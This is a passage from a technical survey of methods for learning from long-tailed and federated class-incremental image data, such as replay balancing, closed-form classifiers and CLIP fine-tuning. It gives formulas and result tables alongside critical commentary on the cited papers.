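$$\lambda=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t/T}}\cdot\left(-\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\log p_k\right),$$

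where $K$ is the number of classes so far and $p_k$ is the share of all training images so far that belong to class $k$. The first factor rises from 0.50 to 0.73 during each stage, so the network is freest to learn at the beginning. The second is the normalized entropy of the class counts, which is 1 when all classes are equally large and approaches 0 when one class dominates.

For ordered CIFAR-100-LT at an IF of 100, the second factor is about 0.95 for the first 50 classes and 0.87 for all 100, so it weakens distillation by at most 13%. Yet in tests without the large first stage, it added 1.2 to 4.7 points to overall accuracy. A run with a constant factor of 0.9 would show whether this gain depends on the entropy or only on slightly weaker distillation.

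The second addition smooths the gradients. With $g$ for the current gradient and $\bar g$ for its running average, the update uses

$$g'=g-0.1\,(g-\bar g).$$

The paper's formula has a plus sign, which would amplify sudden changes, but the text describes the term as a penalty on them. Sakai and Hotta report that smoothing raised accuracy on the rarest group by about three points without lowering it on the common classes.

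Their results for the benchmark with 50 classes in the first stage are overall accuracies in percent. iCaRL and PODNet are older methods that use distillation and were not designed for long-tailed data:

| Method | Ordered, 5 stages | Ordered, 10 stages | Shuffled, 5 stages | Shuffled, 10 stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 21.2 | 20.4 | 21.6 | 21.0 |
| PODNet | 30.0 | 29.6 | 35.6 | 35.5 |
| Gradient reweighting | 31.4 | 26.5 | 37.4 | 34.3 |
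| Gradient reweighting with both additions | 33.8 | 29.1 | 38.5 | 36.2 |

The additions improved gradient reweighting by 1.1 to 2.6 points in all four settings, but PODNet was still slightly better in the ordered version with ten stages. The paper does not give separate accuracies for early and late classes, which are most needed to interpret the ordered scores.

Learning classes in order from common to rare does not always lower the final score. On Food101-LT, a long-tailed set of food photographs, gradient reweighting scored 33.5% with the classes in this order and 21.5% with them shuffled, when the network started from scratch and learned in ten equal stages. Sakai and Hotta attribute the gap to greater forgetting when class sizes change unpredictably. Better early features may also contribute, as in the experiments by Molahasani and colleagues, where starting with the largest classes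 worked best. The smaller differences may also be noise, and the paper does not report how much scores vary between runs. For example, gradient reweighting on shuffled CIFAR-100-LT scored 29.7% with ten stages and 34.1% with 20, although more stages usually cause more forgetting.

Text descriptions can supply some of the information missing when a class has only a few images. *Compensating Visual Insufficiency with Stratified Language Guidance for Long-Tail Class Incremental Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and uses a language model to describe each class. If the descriptions of a rare class are too similar to those of other classes, the language model writes more specific comparisons, up to a fixed limit. The text encoder stays frozen, so the descriptions also serve as stable reference points while the image features change.

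### Do class-incremental methods learn new features at all?

Kim and Han asked in 2023 whether class-incremental methods succeed because they retain old features or because they learn new ones. They retrained the output layer after each stage and found that most methods' features were no better after the last stage than after the first. They concluded that these methods heavily favor stability over plasticity.

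Later work supports the observation more clearly than the explanation. Features can end up no better than they started either because they hardly changed or because the network learned new ones and then overwrote them. Hess and colleagues favor the second possibility, which fits the severe feature forgetting in their experiments. Probing the features immediately after each stage would show which happened.

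In either case, if stages with hundreds of images per class don't lastingly improve the features, a stage with 60 images in total is unlikely to do so. Most of what the network can usefully learn about rare classes may then be where to place them among the features it already has.

### Why local penalties protect shared knowledge poorly

In a federation, each client could apply elastic weight consolidation (EWC) or Learning without Forgetting to its own training. But a client can only measure which weights matter for the data it holds. Suppose a weight is essential for recognizing pangolins, and only one of ten equally large clients has pangolin images. That client's penalty keeps the weight in place, but the other nine clients' penalties don't protect it. If each of those nine raises the weight by 0.1, the average rises by 0.09, almost as much as it would without any penalty.

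Skew between clients is only part of the problem. *Partition-Invariant Federated Class-Incremental Learning via Closed-Form Aggregation of Sufficient Statistics* (Dopico-Castro, Fontenla-Romero and colleagues, 2026) reports results for federated EWC and Learning without Forgetting on CIFAR-100, with classes arriving in ten stages of ten. Even when all clients had the same mix of classes, EWC reached only 25.4% accuracy, with 73 points of forgetting. With strong skew, its accuracy fell to 21.1%. EWC must therefore have failed mainly for reasons that also apply to a single model, such as falling logits for old classes and importance scores that are too low for classes the network knows well. Skew hurt Learning without Forgetting more, lowering its accuracy from 41.8% to 27.5%.

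*Federated Continual Learning as a Distributed Drift-Plus-Penalty Control Problem* (Shah, Somireddy and colleagues, 2026) reports a second set of tests, in which both penalties helped less as skew increased. With nearly identical clients, EWC was 3.8 points more accurate than plain federated averaging, and Learning without Forgetting was 2.8 points more accurate. With strongly skewed clients (Dirichlet $\alpha$ of 0.1), EWC's lead was only 0.9 points, and Learning without Forgetting was 2.1 points less accurate than federated averaging.

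### Balancing replay across clients

Replay gives clients real examples of the old classes and often works much better. In a January 2026 experiment with seasonal changes in the data, accuracy fell from 74% to 28%, and a small replay buffer restored it. But as new classes keep arriving, the buffer has to cover more of them. Clients that choose their examples independently may also together store many images of one class and none of another.

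Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Class-wise Balancing Data Replay for Federated Class-Incremental Learning*, coordinate the choice through the server. Their method, FedCBDR, works as follows:

1. After a stage, each client computes the features of its images with the global model. It multiplies them by random matrices that hide the individual values but preserve the overall geometry, and uploads the result.
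2. The server combines the uploads and finds the main directions in which the features vary.
3. Each image gets a leverage score, which measures how much it contributes to those directions.
4. The server draws images with probabilities based on these scores and tells each client which of its own images to keep.

A simple case shows why this tends to balance the classes. With $X$ for the matrix of all features, the leverage score of an image with features $\phi$ is

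$$\phi^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}\phi.$$

If 1,000 dog images all have the features $(1,0)$ and five pangolin images all have $(0,1)$, each dog image gets a score of 0.001 and each pangolin image gets 0.2. The scores in each class add up to 1, so the server draws from both classes equally often. Real classes share features, which makes the balance less exact, and unusual or mislabelled images can also get high scores.

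FedCBDR also corrects the imbalance between a few stored images and many new ones. During training, it divides the logits of old classes by a number below 1, such as 0.9, and those of new classes by a number above 1, such as 1.1. With these values, the same error in the predicted probabilities produces a 22% larger gradient for an old class's logit than for a new one's. FedCBDR also gives stored images more weight in the loss.

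On CIFAR-100 in ten stages with an $\alpha$ of 0.1, FedCBDR reached 45.1%, compared with 29.3% for Re-Fed, where clients choose their stored images locally. With an $\alpha$ of 1, its lead shrank from 16 points to 7, which fits the idea that coordination matters most when clients differ. The changes to the loss contributed little, since at an $\alpha$ of 0.5, replay alone reached 46.3% and the full method 46.5%.

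All these classes were equally large across the federation. Qi and colleagues describe sampling for globally imbalanced data as an open problem. If the clients have only five pangolin images between them, balanced sampling can make sure they keep all five, but the network will see the same five repeatedly.

### Controlling forgetting in each round

The strength of replay is usually fixed in advance, even though some stages cause more forgetting than others. FedQCL, the method that Shah and colleagues introduced in August 2026, adjusts it during training. For each earlier stage $k$, a client keeps a number $Q_k$, called a virtual queue, which grows when the model forgets that stage. After each round, the client computes

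$$Q_k \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; Q_k + L_k(\theta) - L_k(\theta_{\text{prev}}) - \delta\bigr),$$

where $L_k$ is the loss on its stored images from stage $k$, $\theta$ its current weights, $\theta_{\text{prev}}$ the global model from the end of the previous stage and $\delta$ the amount of forgetting that it tolerates. Local training then minimizes

$$V\,L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\sum_k Q_k\,L_k(\theta).$$

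With a tolerance of 1, loss increases of 1.5, 1.5 and 0.8 in three successive rounds bring the queue to 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. A higher $V$ gives more weight to new classes. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on the newest classes peaked at a $V$ of about 100 to 200, while a $V$ of 10 held back learning.

The main experiments used a generous tolerance of 1. A loss increase of that size means that the probability of the correct class has fallen, on average, to about 37% of its earlier value. Each queue starts at zero, so stored images from a stage have no influence until forgetting exceeds the tolerance, much as protection in the stability gap begins only after some forgetting.

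The table compares FedQCL on CIFAR-100 with DER++, a replay method that also makes the model reproduce its earlier logits for stored images. Accuracy is in percent and forgetting in points:

| Test | FedQCL, accuracy | FedQCL, forgetting | DER++, accuracy | DER++, forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model knows which stage an image belongs to | 54.5 | 5 | 51.0 | 6 |
| Stage unknown, nearly identical clients | 24.9 | 11 | 24.3 | 13 |
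| Stage unknown, $\alpha$ of 0.1 | 14.7 | 24 | 14.0 | 6 |

FedQCL's lead is 3.5 points when the model is given the stage and can use a separate output layer for it. Without this information, the lead is only about 0.6 points, and under strong skew FedQCL forgot four times as much as DER++. In those harder tests, FedQCL also matched earlier logits, as DER++ does, so the queues seem to have added little.

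The first test also included FOT, a federated form of gradient projection. Its forgetting was only one point, but its accuracy was 41.2%, 13 points below FedQCL's, because its constraints limited new learning. FedQCL also has a weakness with rare classes, because each queue tracks the average loss of a whole stage. If the loss on the other classes stayed low, the model could forget one class without the queue growing. A separate queue for each class would prevent this.

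### Output layers without gradient updates

If later stages add little to the features, one could freeze a pretrained feature extractor and learn only the output layer. Tang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *AFCL*, do this without gradient descent. They replace cross-entropy with squared error, for which the best output weights have an exact formula. With $F$ for the matrix of all features, $Y$ for the labels (1 for the correct class and 0 for the others) and $\gamma$ for a small constant, the solution is

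$$W=(F^\top F+\gamma I)^{-1}F^\top Y.$$

Both products are sums over images, so the server can add up the totals from each client and stage. This gives the same weights as joint training, regardless of which client holds each image or when it arrives.

Averaging separately trained weights does not have this property. Suppose there is one feature, $\gamma$ is zero, and the task is to predict 1 for dogs and 0 for everything else. The first client has two dogs with feature values of 1 and 2, so its best weight is $3/5=0.6$. The second has a cat with a value of 1, so its best weight is 0. Averaging these weights in proportion to the number of images gives 0.4. Adding the clients' sums before dividing gives $3/6=0.5$, the weight that joint training would find.

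The formula also solves the problem of comparing old and new classes. Images from earlier stages remain in $F^\top F$, where they count as examples that do not belong to the new class. On CIFAR-100, AFCL reached 58.6% with any number of stages and any amount of skew, without storing any images. The uploads can reveal information about a client's data, although Tang and colleagues claim they cannot. If a client has only one image, its share of $F^\top F$ is $\phi\phi^\top$, which reveals the image's features up to their sign.

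FedIAL, which Dopico-Castro and colleagues introduced in November 2026, solves a separate weighted problem for each class. Its summary for a new class contains only images from the current stage, so the output layer gets no old images as examples of where that class should score low. To provide such examples, clients store feature vectors of old classes, and the server sets how many copies they use so that every old class counts as much as the largest new one. If the largest new class has 500 images and a client holds three of the ten stored vectors of an old class, that client uses 150 copies in total.

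On CIFAR-100 in ten stages, FedIAL reached 57.5% accuracy with 14 points of forgetting. When each client balanced its replay without coordination, accuracy fell to 24.2% and forgetting rose to 72 points. Solving for the output layer exactly also contributed, since training it by gradient descent on the same frozen features gave 48.7% accuracy and 33 points of forgetting. FedIAL's accuracy stayed between 57.4% and 57.9% at every level of skew.

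FedIAL may not need stored vectors. Every earlier image is a negative example for a new class and has the same weight, so one shared sum over all earlier images could provide the missing evidence exactly, much as in AFCL. The paper does not compare the two methods, and their similar accuracies were measured under different test conditions.

Matching joint training exactly is less helpful for rare classes, because joint training gives them little weight. The AFCL formula counts each image equally, so five pangolin images have as little influence as they would in a pooled dataset. If clients sent separate sums for each class, the server could give rare classes more weight. But neither method's experiments include classes that are rare across the whole federation.

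### What frozen features give up

AFCL comes with separate scores for stability, the average accuracy on earlier stages, and plasticity, the average accuracy on each stage just after training. The table gives both for CIFAR-100, in percent, after two, five and ten stages. TARGET and FedCBC replay artificial examples of old classes:

| Method | Stability after 2 / 5 / 10 stages | Plasticity after 2 / 5 / 10 stages |
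|---|---|---|
| AFCL | 38.9 / 50.1 / 58.6 | 38.2 / 49.9 / 58.6 |
| FedCBC | 45.2 / 35.6 / 29.5 | 44.3 / 39.3 / 29.0 |
| TARGET | 49.9 / 15.4 / 10.3 | 40.3 / 47.4 / 16.8 |

AFCL ends far ahead, although its plasticity score after the first stage was only 30.1%, compared with 87.0% for TARGET. That early gap suggests that trainable features fit the first classes much better. However, the scores may not be fully reliable. On the other two datasets, each of the eight methods has exactly the same stability after two stages as plasticity after one, which is implausible for methods that forget. For AFCL and FedCBC, final plasticity on CIFAR-100 also equals overall accuracy to two decimal places, so it may not measure only new classes.

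An experiment with FedIAL measures the cost of freezing more directly. Dopico-Castro and colleagues used ImageNet-R, whose drawings and other renditions differ from the photographs in the pretraining data, and a larger pretrained network. They added small trainable layers, called adapters, to the frozen network and varied how long these could learn:

| Adapters | Final accuracy (%) | Average accuracy over all stages (%) | Forgetting (points) | Energy (Wh) |
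|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 74.1 | 3.8 | 504 |
| Trained in the first stage only | 72.0 | 80.1 | 3.0 | 588 |
| Trained in every stage | 72.2 | 81.8 | 3.9 | 2,400 |

Complete freezing lowered performance by about six points, and adapting in the first stage recovered almost all of that loss. This agrees with Kim and Han's finding that later stages add little to the final features. Continued adaptation still raised the average over all stages by 1.8 points, so its benefits were partly temporary. The first-stage result may not hold when common classes arrive before rare ones, because the first stage would then adapt the features to common classes only.

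*DOLFIN* (Moussadek, Salami and Calderara, 2025) keeps adapting the model in every stage but restricts the direction of the changes. It adds a product $AB$ of two narrow matrices to some of the frozen network's weights. In each stage, $A$ stays fixed and the clients train only $B$. As in gradient projection, the columns of $A$ are supposed to be perpendicular to the directions that mattered in earlier stages.

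Averaging can undo this separation. If one client's earlier data used the direction $(1,0)$, that client uses $(0,1)$ for the next stage, while a client whose earlier data used $(0,1)$ uses $(1,0)$. The server's average is $(0.5,0.5)$, which overlaps with the earlier directions of both clients.

DOLFIN was still more accurate than six other methods on three of four datasets, and on the fourth it was within a percentage point of the best. On ImageNet-R, its accuracy was 74.5% with the milder skew and 69.6% with the stronger one, compared with 84.0% for joint training. The paper reports only final accuracy, so it's unclear whether the gap comes from forgetting or from restricted learning.

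All methods that freeze their features depend on the quality of the pretraining. Dopico-Castro and colleagues warn that suitable features may not exist for medical or satellite images.

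## Fine-tuning pretrained models on imbalanced data

A network with frozen features can't adapt to images that differ from its pretraining data, so researchers often fine-tune it by training some or all of its weights further on the new task. But a large pretrained model may already recognize the rare classes quite well, and fine-tuning it on long-tailed data can then make it worse at them.

### Classifying from class names

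CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which its developers trained together on pictures with captions. It can classify a photograph without any training on the task. The text encoder turns a phrase such as "a photo of a pangolin" into features $\psi_c$ for each class $c$, and the image encoder turns the photograph into features $\phi(x)$. The logit of a class is the cosine similarity of the two, multiplied by a constant:

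$$f_c(x)=\sigma\cos\bigl(\phi(x),\psi_c\bigr).$$

The untuned model does not use the number of training images per class in a benchmark, so it should not favor the common classes. On ImageNet-LT, its accuracy is 67.9% on many-shot, 66.5% on medium-shot and 66.7% on few-shot classes.

This evenness partly reflects how researchers build benchmarks. Tractors are rare in CIFAR-100-LT because its creators removed most of the tractor images, but they are not rare on the internet. Pretrained models can still be inaccurate on classes that are hard to find anywhere. Shi, Wei and Li (2025) found in *LIFT+* that untuned CLIP identifies the broad categories of iNaturalist 2018, such as kingdom and phylum, but does poorly on individual species.

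### How fine-tuning erodes the balance

*Fine-Tuning Impairs the Balancedness of Foundation Models in Long-tailed Personalized Federated Learning* tests several ways of fine-tuning CLIP across 20 clients, all of which leave most of its weights frozen. PromptFL replaces the words "a photo of a" with a few vectors that the clients train and the server averages. CLIPLoRA adds low-rank adapters, which are products of two narrow matrices, to the frozen weights. FedClip trains a small extra module. The accuracies of the global models on ImageNet-LT, in percent, were:

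| Model | Many | Medium | Few | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned CLIP | 67.9 | 66.5 | 66.7 | 67.1 |
| PromptFL | 76.2 | 63.7 | 58.4 | 67.8 |
| CLIPLoRA | 80.9 | 65.8 | 52.9 | 70.2 |
| FedClip | 74.6 | 65.7 | 59.5 | 69.0 |

All three improved overall but lost between 7 and 14 points on the few group. On other datasets, fine-tuning sometimes lowered even overall accuracy. On CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance factor (IF) of 100, untuned CLIP reached 64.8%, PromptFL 62.0%, and CLIPLoRA 75.0%. On long-tailed versions of Food-101 and Oxford Pets, none of the ten competing fine-tuned global models matched the untuned model.

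Ordinary cross-entropy explains part of the decline because it rewards a preference for common classes, which the untuned model did not have. If this preference were the only cause, logit adjustment should restore the balance, but it did not in the paper's experiments.

In *Cross-Prompt Inference Mitigates Rare-Class Suppression in Imbalanced VLM Finetuning*, Ben Baruch, Biham and colleagues (2026) examined whether models retain their knowledge of rare classes after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned language models that accept images and write out the class name, using ten frequent and ten rare classes from each of six datasets. On the datasets with closely related classes, accuracy on frequent classes rose to nearly 100% within one pass through the data, while accuracy on rare classes fell below its level before fine-tuning. The drop was larger when the imbalance was more severe and when each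 rare class resembled a frequent one.

The prompts in their main experiments included short descriptions of the classes. When the team tested a fine-tuned model on Food-101 with different descriptions from those used in training, accuracy on rare classes rose from 65.7% to 71.7%, averaged over the alternative prompts, while accuracy on frequent classes fell by only 0.2 points. The weights were the same in both tests, so the model still had at least some of the knowledge it seemed to have lost in fine-tuning. On CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, accuracy rose by 5.5 points on rare classes but fell by 6.6 on frequent ones, which looks more like a shift in the decision boundary than recovered knowledge.

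A second experiment by Ben Baruch and colleagues seems to show a much larger recovery. They split each layer's computation into what the original layer would have done and what fine-tuning added, then removed the added part. On Food-101, this raised accuracy on rare classes by 21 points, to 89.2%. On a set of aircraft photographs, accuracy rose from 34.3% to 77.7%. These gains show that the added computation caused much of the decline. They are weak evidence that the fine-tuned weights still held the knowledge, because the method uses the original weights to compute the original part.

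### Why updating fewer weights can help

Full fine-tuning lets every weight change. Shi and colleagues first reported in *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) that this harms rare classes, even with a loss that corrects for class size. Full fine-tuning reached 71.6% on ImageNet-LT, compared with 73.6% when they trained only the output layer. On Places-LT, the scores were 46.6% and 48.4%.

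They traced the problem to the features. After full fine-tuning, the distances between a rare class's images and the class average were distributed differently in training and test data. Given five photographs of pangolins, a network with millions of adjustable weights can learn features that suit only those five. Logit adjustment and balanced softmax can't correct this, because both assume that images within a class follow the same distribution in training and testing.

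Limiting the number of trainable weights reduced the mismatch, even when the weights were chosen arbitrarily. Training between 0.1% and 2% of the weights gave the best results. Low-rank adapters impose a similar limit. A 768-by-768 matrix has 589,824 weights, but a rank-8 adapter for it has only 12,288. The adapter can change the matrix by a large amount, but only in eight directions.

LIFT+ trained small modules with a loss that corrects for class size. It initialized its output layer from CLIP's text features, so it did not have to learn the output weights for rare classes from a handful of images. After five passes through the data, it reached 79.9% accuracy on the head classes of ImageNet-LT, 76.1% on the middle classes and 71.7% on the tail classes.

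Training only a few weights is not enough to protect accuracy on rare classes. PromptFL trains only four vectors and still lost accuracy on them, and Ben Baruch and colleagues found that low-rank adapters also suppress these classes. A few weights can easily encode a preference for common classes. Training fewer weights mainly helps keep the model from memorizing the rare images, so it works best together with a correction for class size.

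### Gradient purification and residual personalization

*Fine-Tuning Impairs the Balancedness of Foundation Models in Long-tailed Personalized Federated Learning* introduces FedPuReL, which uses the untuned model as a reference during training. It measures drift from this reference in a way that ignores harmless gains in confidence. Suppose the untuned model gives logits of 2, 1 and 0, and the fine-tuned model gives 4, 2 and 0. The fine-tuned model is more confident, but the classes have the same relative positions. The ordinary Kullback-Leibler divergence between their probabilities is about 0.12. FedPuReL first rescales both sets of logits so that their probabilities have the same entropy, which makes the divergence zero in this case.

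The clients train the shared model as follows:

1. For each batch, a client computes the gradient $g_{\text{task}}$ of the ordinary loss and the gradient $g_{\text{align}}$ of the rescaled divergence from the untuned model.
2. If the dot product of the two gradients is negative, an ordinary step would increase the divergence. The client then removes the conflicting part:

$$\tilde g=g_{\text{task}}-\frac{g_{\text{task}}\cdot g_{\text{align}}}{\lVert g_{\text{align}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{align}}.$$

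3. The client trains with the corrected gradient, and the server averages the results as usual.

As in gradient projection, the model can still learn in directions that don't conflict. If it starts out identical to the untuned model, $g_{\text{align}}$ is zero at first, so the method protects against forgetting only after the model has drifted somewhat. The penalties that lead to the stability gap have the same delay.

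The paper compares purification with two other ways of using the untuned model. One is distillation from its standardized logits, and the other averages its weights with the fine-tuned ones. All the runs below trained prompts on CIFAR-100-LT, and the figures are the global models' accuracies in percent:

| Method | Many | Medium | Few | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptFL | 80.2 | 61.1 | 42.3 | 62.0 |
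| With weight averaging | 78.9 | 62.0 | 49.4 | 63.6 |
| With distillation | 80.8 | 64.3 | 52.6 | 66.4 |
| With gradient purification | 78.6 | 67.1 | 64.7 | 69.8 |

Purification raised accuracy by 22 points on the few-shot classes and lowered it by less than two on the many-shot classes. Overall accuracy was 67.9% with ordinary divergence instead of the rescaled version. The gain was smaller with low-rank adapters, where overall accuracy rose from 75.0% to 77.6%.

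On larger datasets, the method did more to preserve accuracy on rare classes than to improve it. Accuracy on the few group of ImageNet-LT ended between 66.3% and 67.5%, depending on which part of the model the clients trained, compared with 66.7% before fine-tuning. On Places-LT it ended between 35.8% and 39.1%, below the untuned model's 40.3%. FedPuReL also helped when the reference model was weak. On aircraft photographs, untuned CLIP reached 21.5%. FedPuReL with prompts raised this to 32.8%, while the best competing prompt method reached 29.9%.

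The second part of FedPuReL adapts the model to each client. After the shared training ends, the global model stays frozen, and each client trains a private branch whose logits are added to the global ones:

$$f_c^{\text{client}}(x)=f_c^{\text{global}}(x)+f_c^{\text{private}}(x).$$

If the global logits for dog, wolf and pangolin are 2, 1 and 0, a private branch that outputs 0, 0 and 3 changes the prediction from dog to pangolin. Removing the branch restores the global model exactly. The client trains its branch on 0.1 times the loss of the combined prediction plus 0.9 times the loss of the branch's own prediction.

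On test data with each client's own class mix, the private branches raised average accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT from 72.1% to 73.4%. With low-rank adapters, the complete method reached 84.6%, compared with 81.7% for the best alternative. However, the contributions of purification and the private branches are hard to separate. The paper reports that adding private branches without purification raised the *global* model's accuracy from 62.0% to 68.4%. That model is frozen before the branches train, according to the method's description, so its accuracy should not have changed.

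### Client skew and class-aware prompts

Hou, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *CAPT*, studied how differences between clients affect fine-tuning. They tested PromptFL and several other federated prompt methods on CIFAR-100-LT at an IF of 100. Their group scores fit a split into 29 head, 31 middle and 40 tail classes, so the tail includes classes with up to about 30 images. Each cell gives head and tail accuracy in percent, and skew increases from left to right:

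| Method | $\alpha$ of 0.5 | $\alpha$ of 0.1 | $\alpha$ of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptFL | 76.0 / 60.3 | 76.3 / 55.3 | 74.0 / 51.6 |
| FedPGP | 71.2 / 63.3 | 76.3 / 59.7 | 78.7 / 55.8 |
| FedOTP | 75.4 / 45.8 | 72.2 / 52.6 | 70.5 / 57.5 |
| FedTPG | 79.5 / 52.6 | 71.2 / 58.9 | 67.5 / 64.3 |
| CAPT | 79.0 / 71.0 | 78.5 / 70.5 | 78.6 / 69.1 |

Greater skew does not always hurt tail classes more than head classes. In experiments by Hou and colleagues, the gap between head and tail widened from 16 to 22 points for PromptFL as skew increased, but it shrank for FedOTP and FedTPG. They nevertheless present the widening gap as the central problem of prompt tuning on skewed data.

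Their theoretical explanation compares the server's gradient $\hat g$ with the gradient $g_{\text{bal}}$ that would give every class equal weight. If $m$ of $M$ clients take part in a round, the expected squared error is at most

$$\lVert g-g_{\text{bal}}\rVert^2+\frac{1-m/M}{m}\,V,$$

where $g$ is the gradient on all the data and $V$ the average variance between clients. The first term comes from the unequal class sizes and doesn't depend on skew. The second grows with skew and disappears if every client takes part. In their model, with about 540 images per client, lowering $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.05 increases $V$ by roughly 43%. The bound covers the gradient as a whole, so it doesn't show that the additional error falls mainly on rare classes.

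CAPT splits the prompt into a general part, which all classes share, and a class-aware part, which has three trainable vectors for each class. A picture of a dog updates the general part and the dog vectors but not the pangolin vectors. The server groups the clients in two ways. Clients with similar class mixes average their class-aware prompts, so that those with many pangolin pictures learn from one another, and clients with complementary mixes average their general prompts. To allow this grouping, each client uploads the size of its gradients for each class once, which reveals roughly which classes it holds.

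Grouping the clients seems to matter more than the class-aware prompts. On CIFAR-10-LT, tail accuracy was 84.9% with a general prompt alone, 86.4% with class-aware prompts added, and 93.1% with client grouping added as well. The loss for the class-aware prompts includes the estimated class frequencies, as in balanced softmax. Hou and colleagues did not test the prompts without this correction, so part of the gain on the tail may come from moving the decision boundary.

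### Fine-tuning CLIP on common classes first

Molahasani and colleagues applied their approach of training on common classes before rare ones to CLIP. They used CIFAR-100-LT at an IF of 100, with 60 head and 40 tail classes in the sequential runs:

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (untuned CLIP) | 64.5 |
| New output layer only | 60.0 |
| Trained border of pixels around each image | 60.4 |
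| Full fine-tuning on all classes | 73.4 |
| Sequential full fine-tuning, no protection | 48.0 |
| Sequential, protected, with prompts | 79.2 |

Without protection, sequential training left the model 16.5 points less accurate than it would have been with no training at all. The model must still have recognized some common classes, because classifying every tail image correctly would give an overall accuracy of only 40%. It must have classified at least 13% of the head images correctly, whereas accuracy on the common classes fell to zero in the newsgroup experiment.

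The two runs with the fewest trainable weights also ended below the untuned model. Unlike in LIFT+, the new output layer did not start from CLIP's text features, so it had to learn each rare class from as few as five images. Full fine-tuning did better here, another sign that the starting point and the loss matter as well as the number of trainable weights.

The protected run used DualPrompt, which inserts trained vectors into several layers of the image encoder. Some vectors are the same for every image, and the model selects others from a pool to suit each image. The only other trainable parts were the output layer and the small normalization layers. But Molahasani and colleagues also replayed stored head images and used distillation from a copy of the model saved after the head stage. They initialized the output layer from text features and trained with balanced softmax. At test time,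 they averaged the logits for each image and its mirror image, then applied logit adjustment.

The gain of 5.8 points over full fine-tuning therefore has no single cause. The paper doesn't include a run with the same prompts and corrections but all classes trained together, so it's unclear how much the sequential order adds. It also gives only overall accuracy for this experiment, so the separate effects on common and rare classes are unknown. Sequential training may not be necessary for results this good. On CIFAR-100-LT, LIFT+ trained on all classes at once and beat BALLAD, an earlier CLIP-based method, by 3.9 points, while the protected sequential run beat BALLAD's published score by 1.4 points. However, LIFT+ used a version of CLIP that divides images into smaller patches, which may account for some of its lead.
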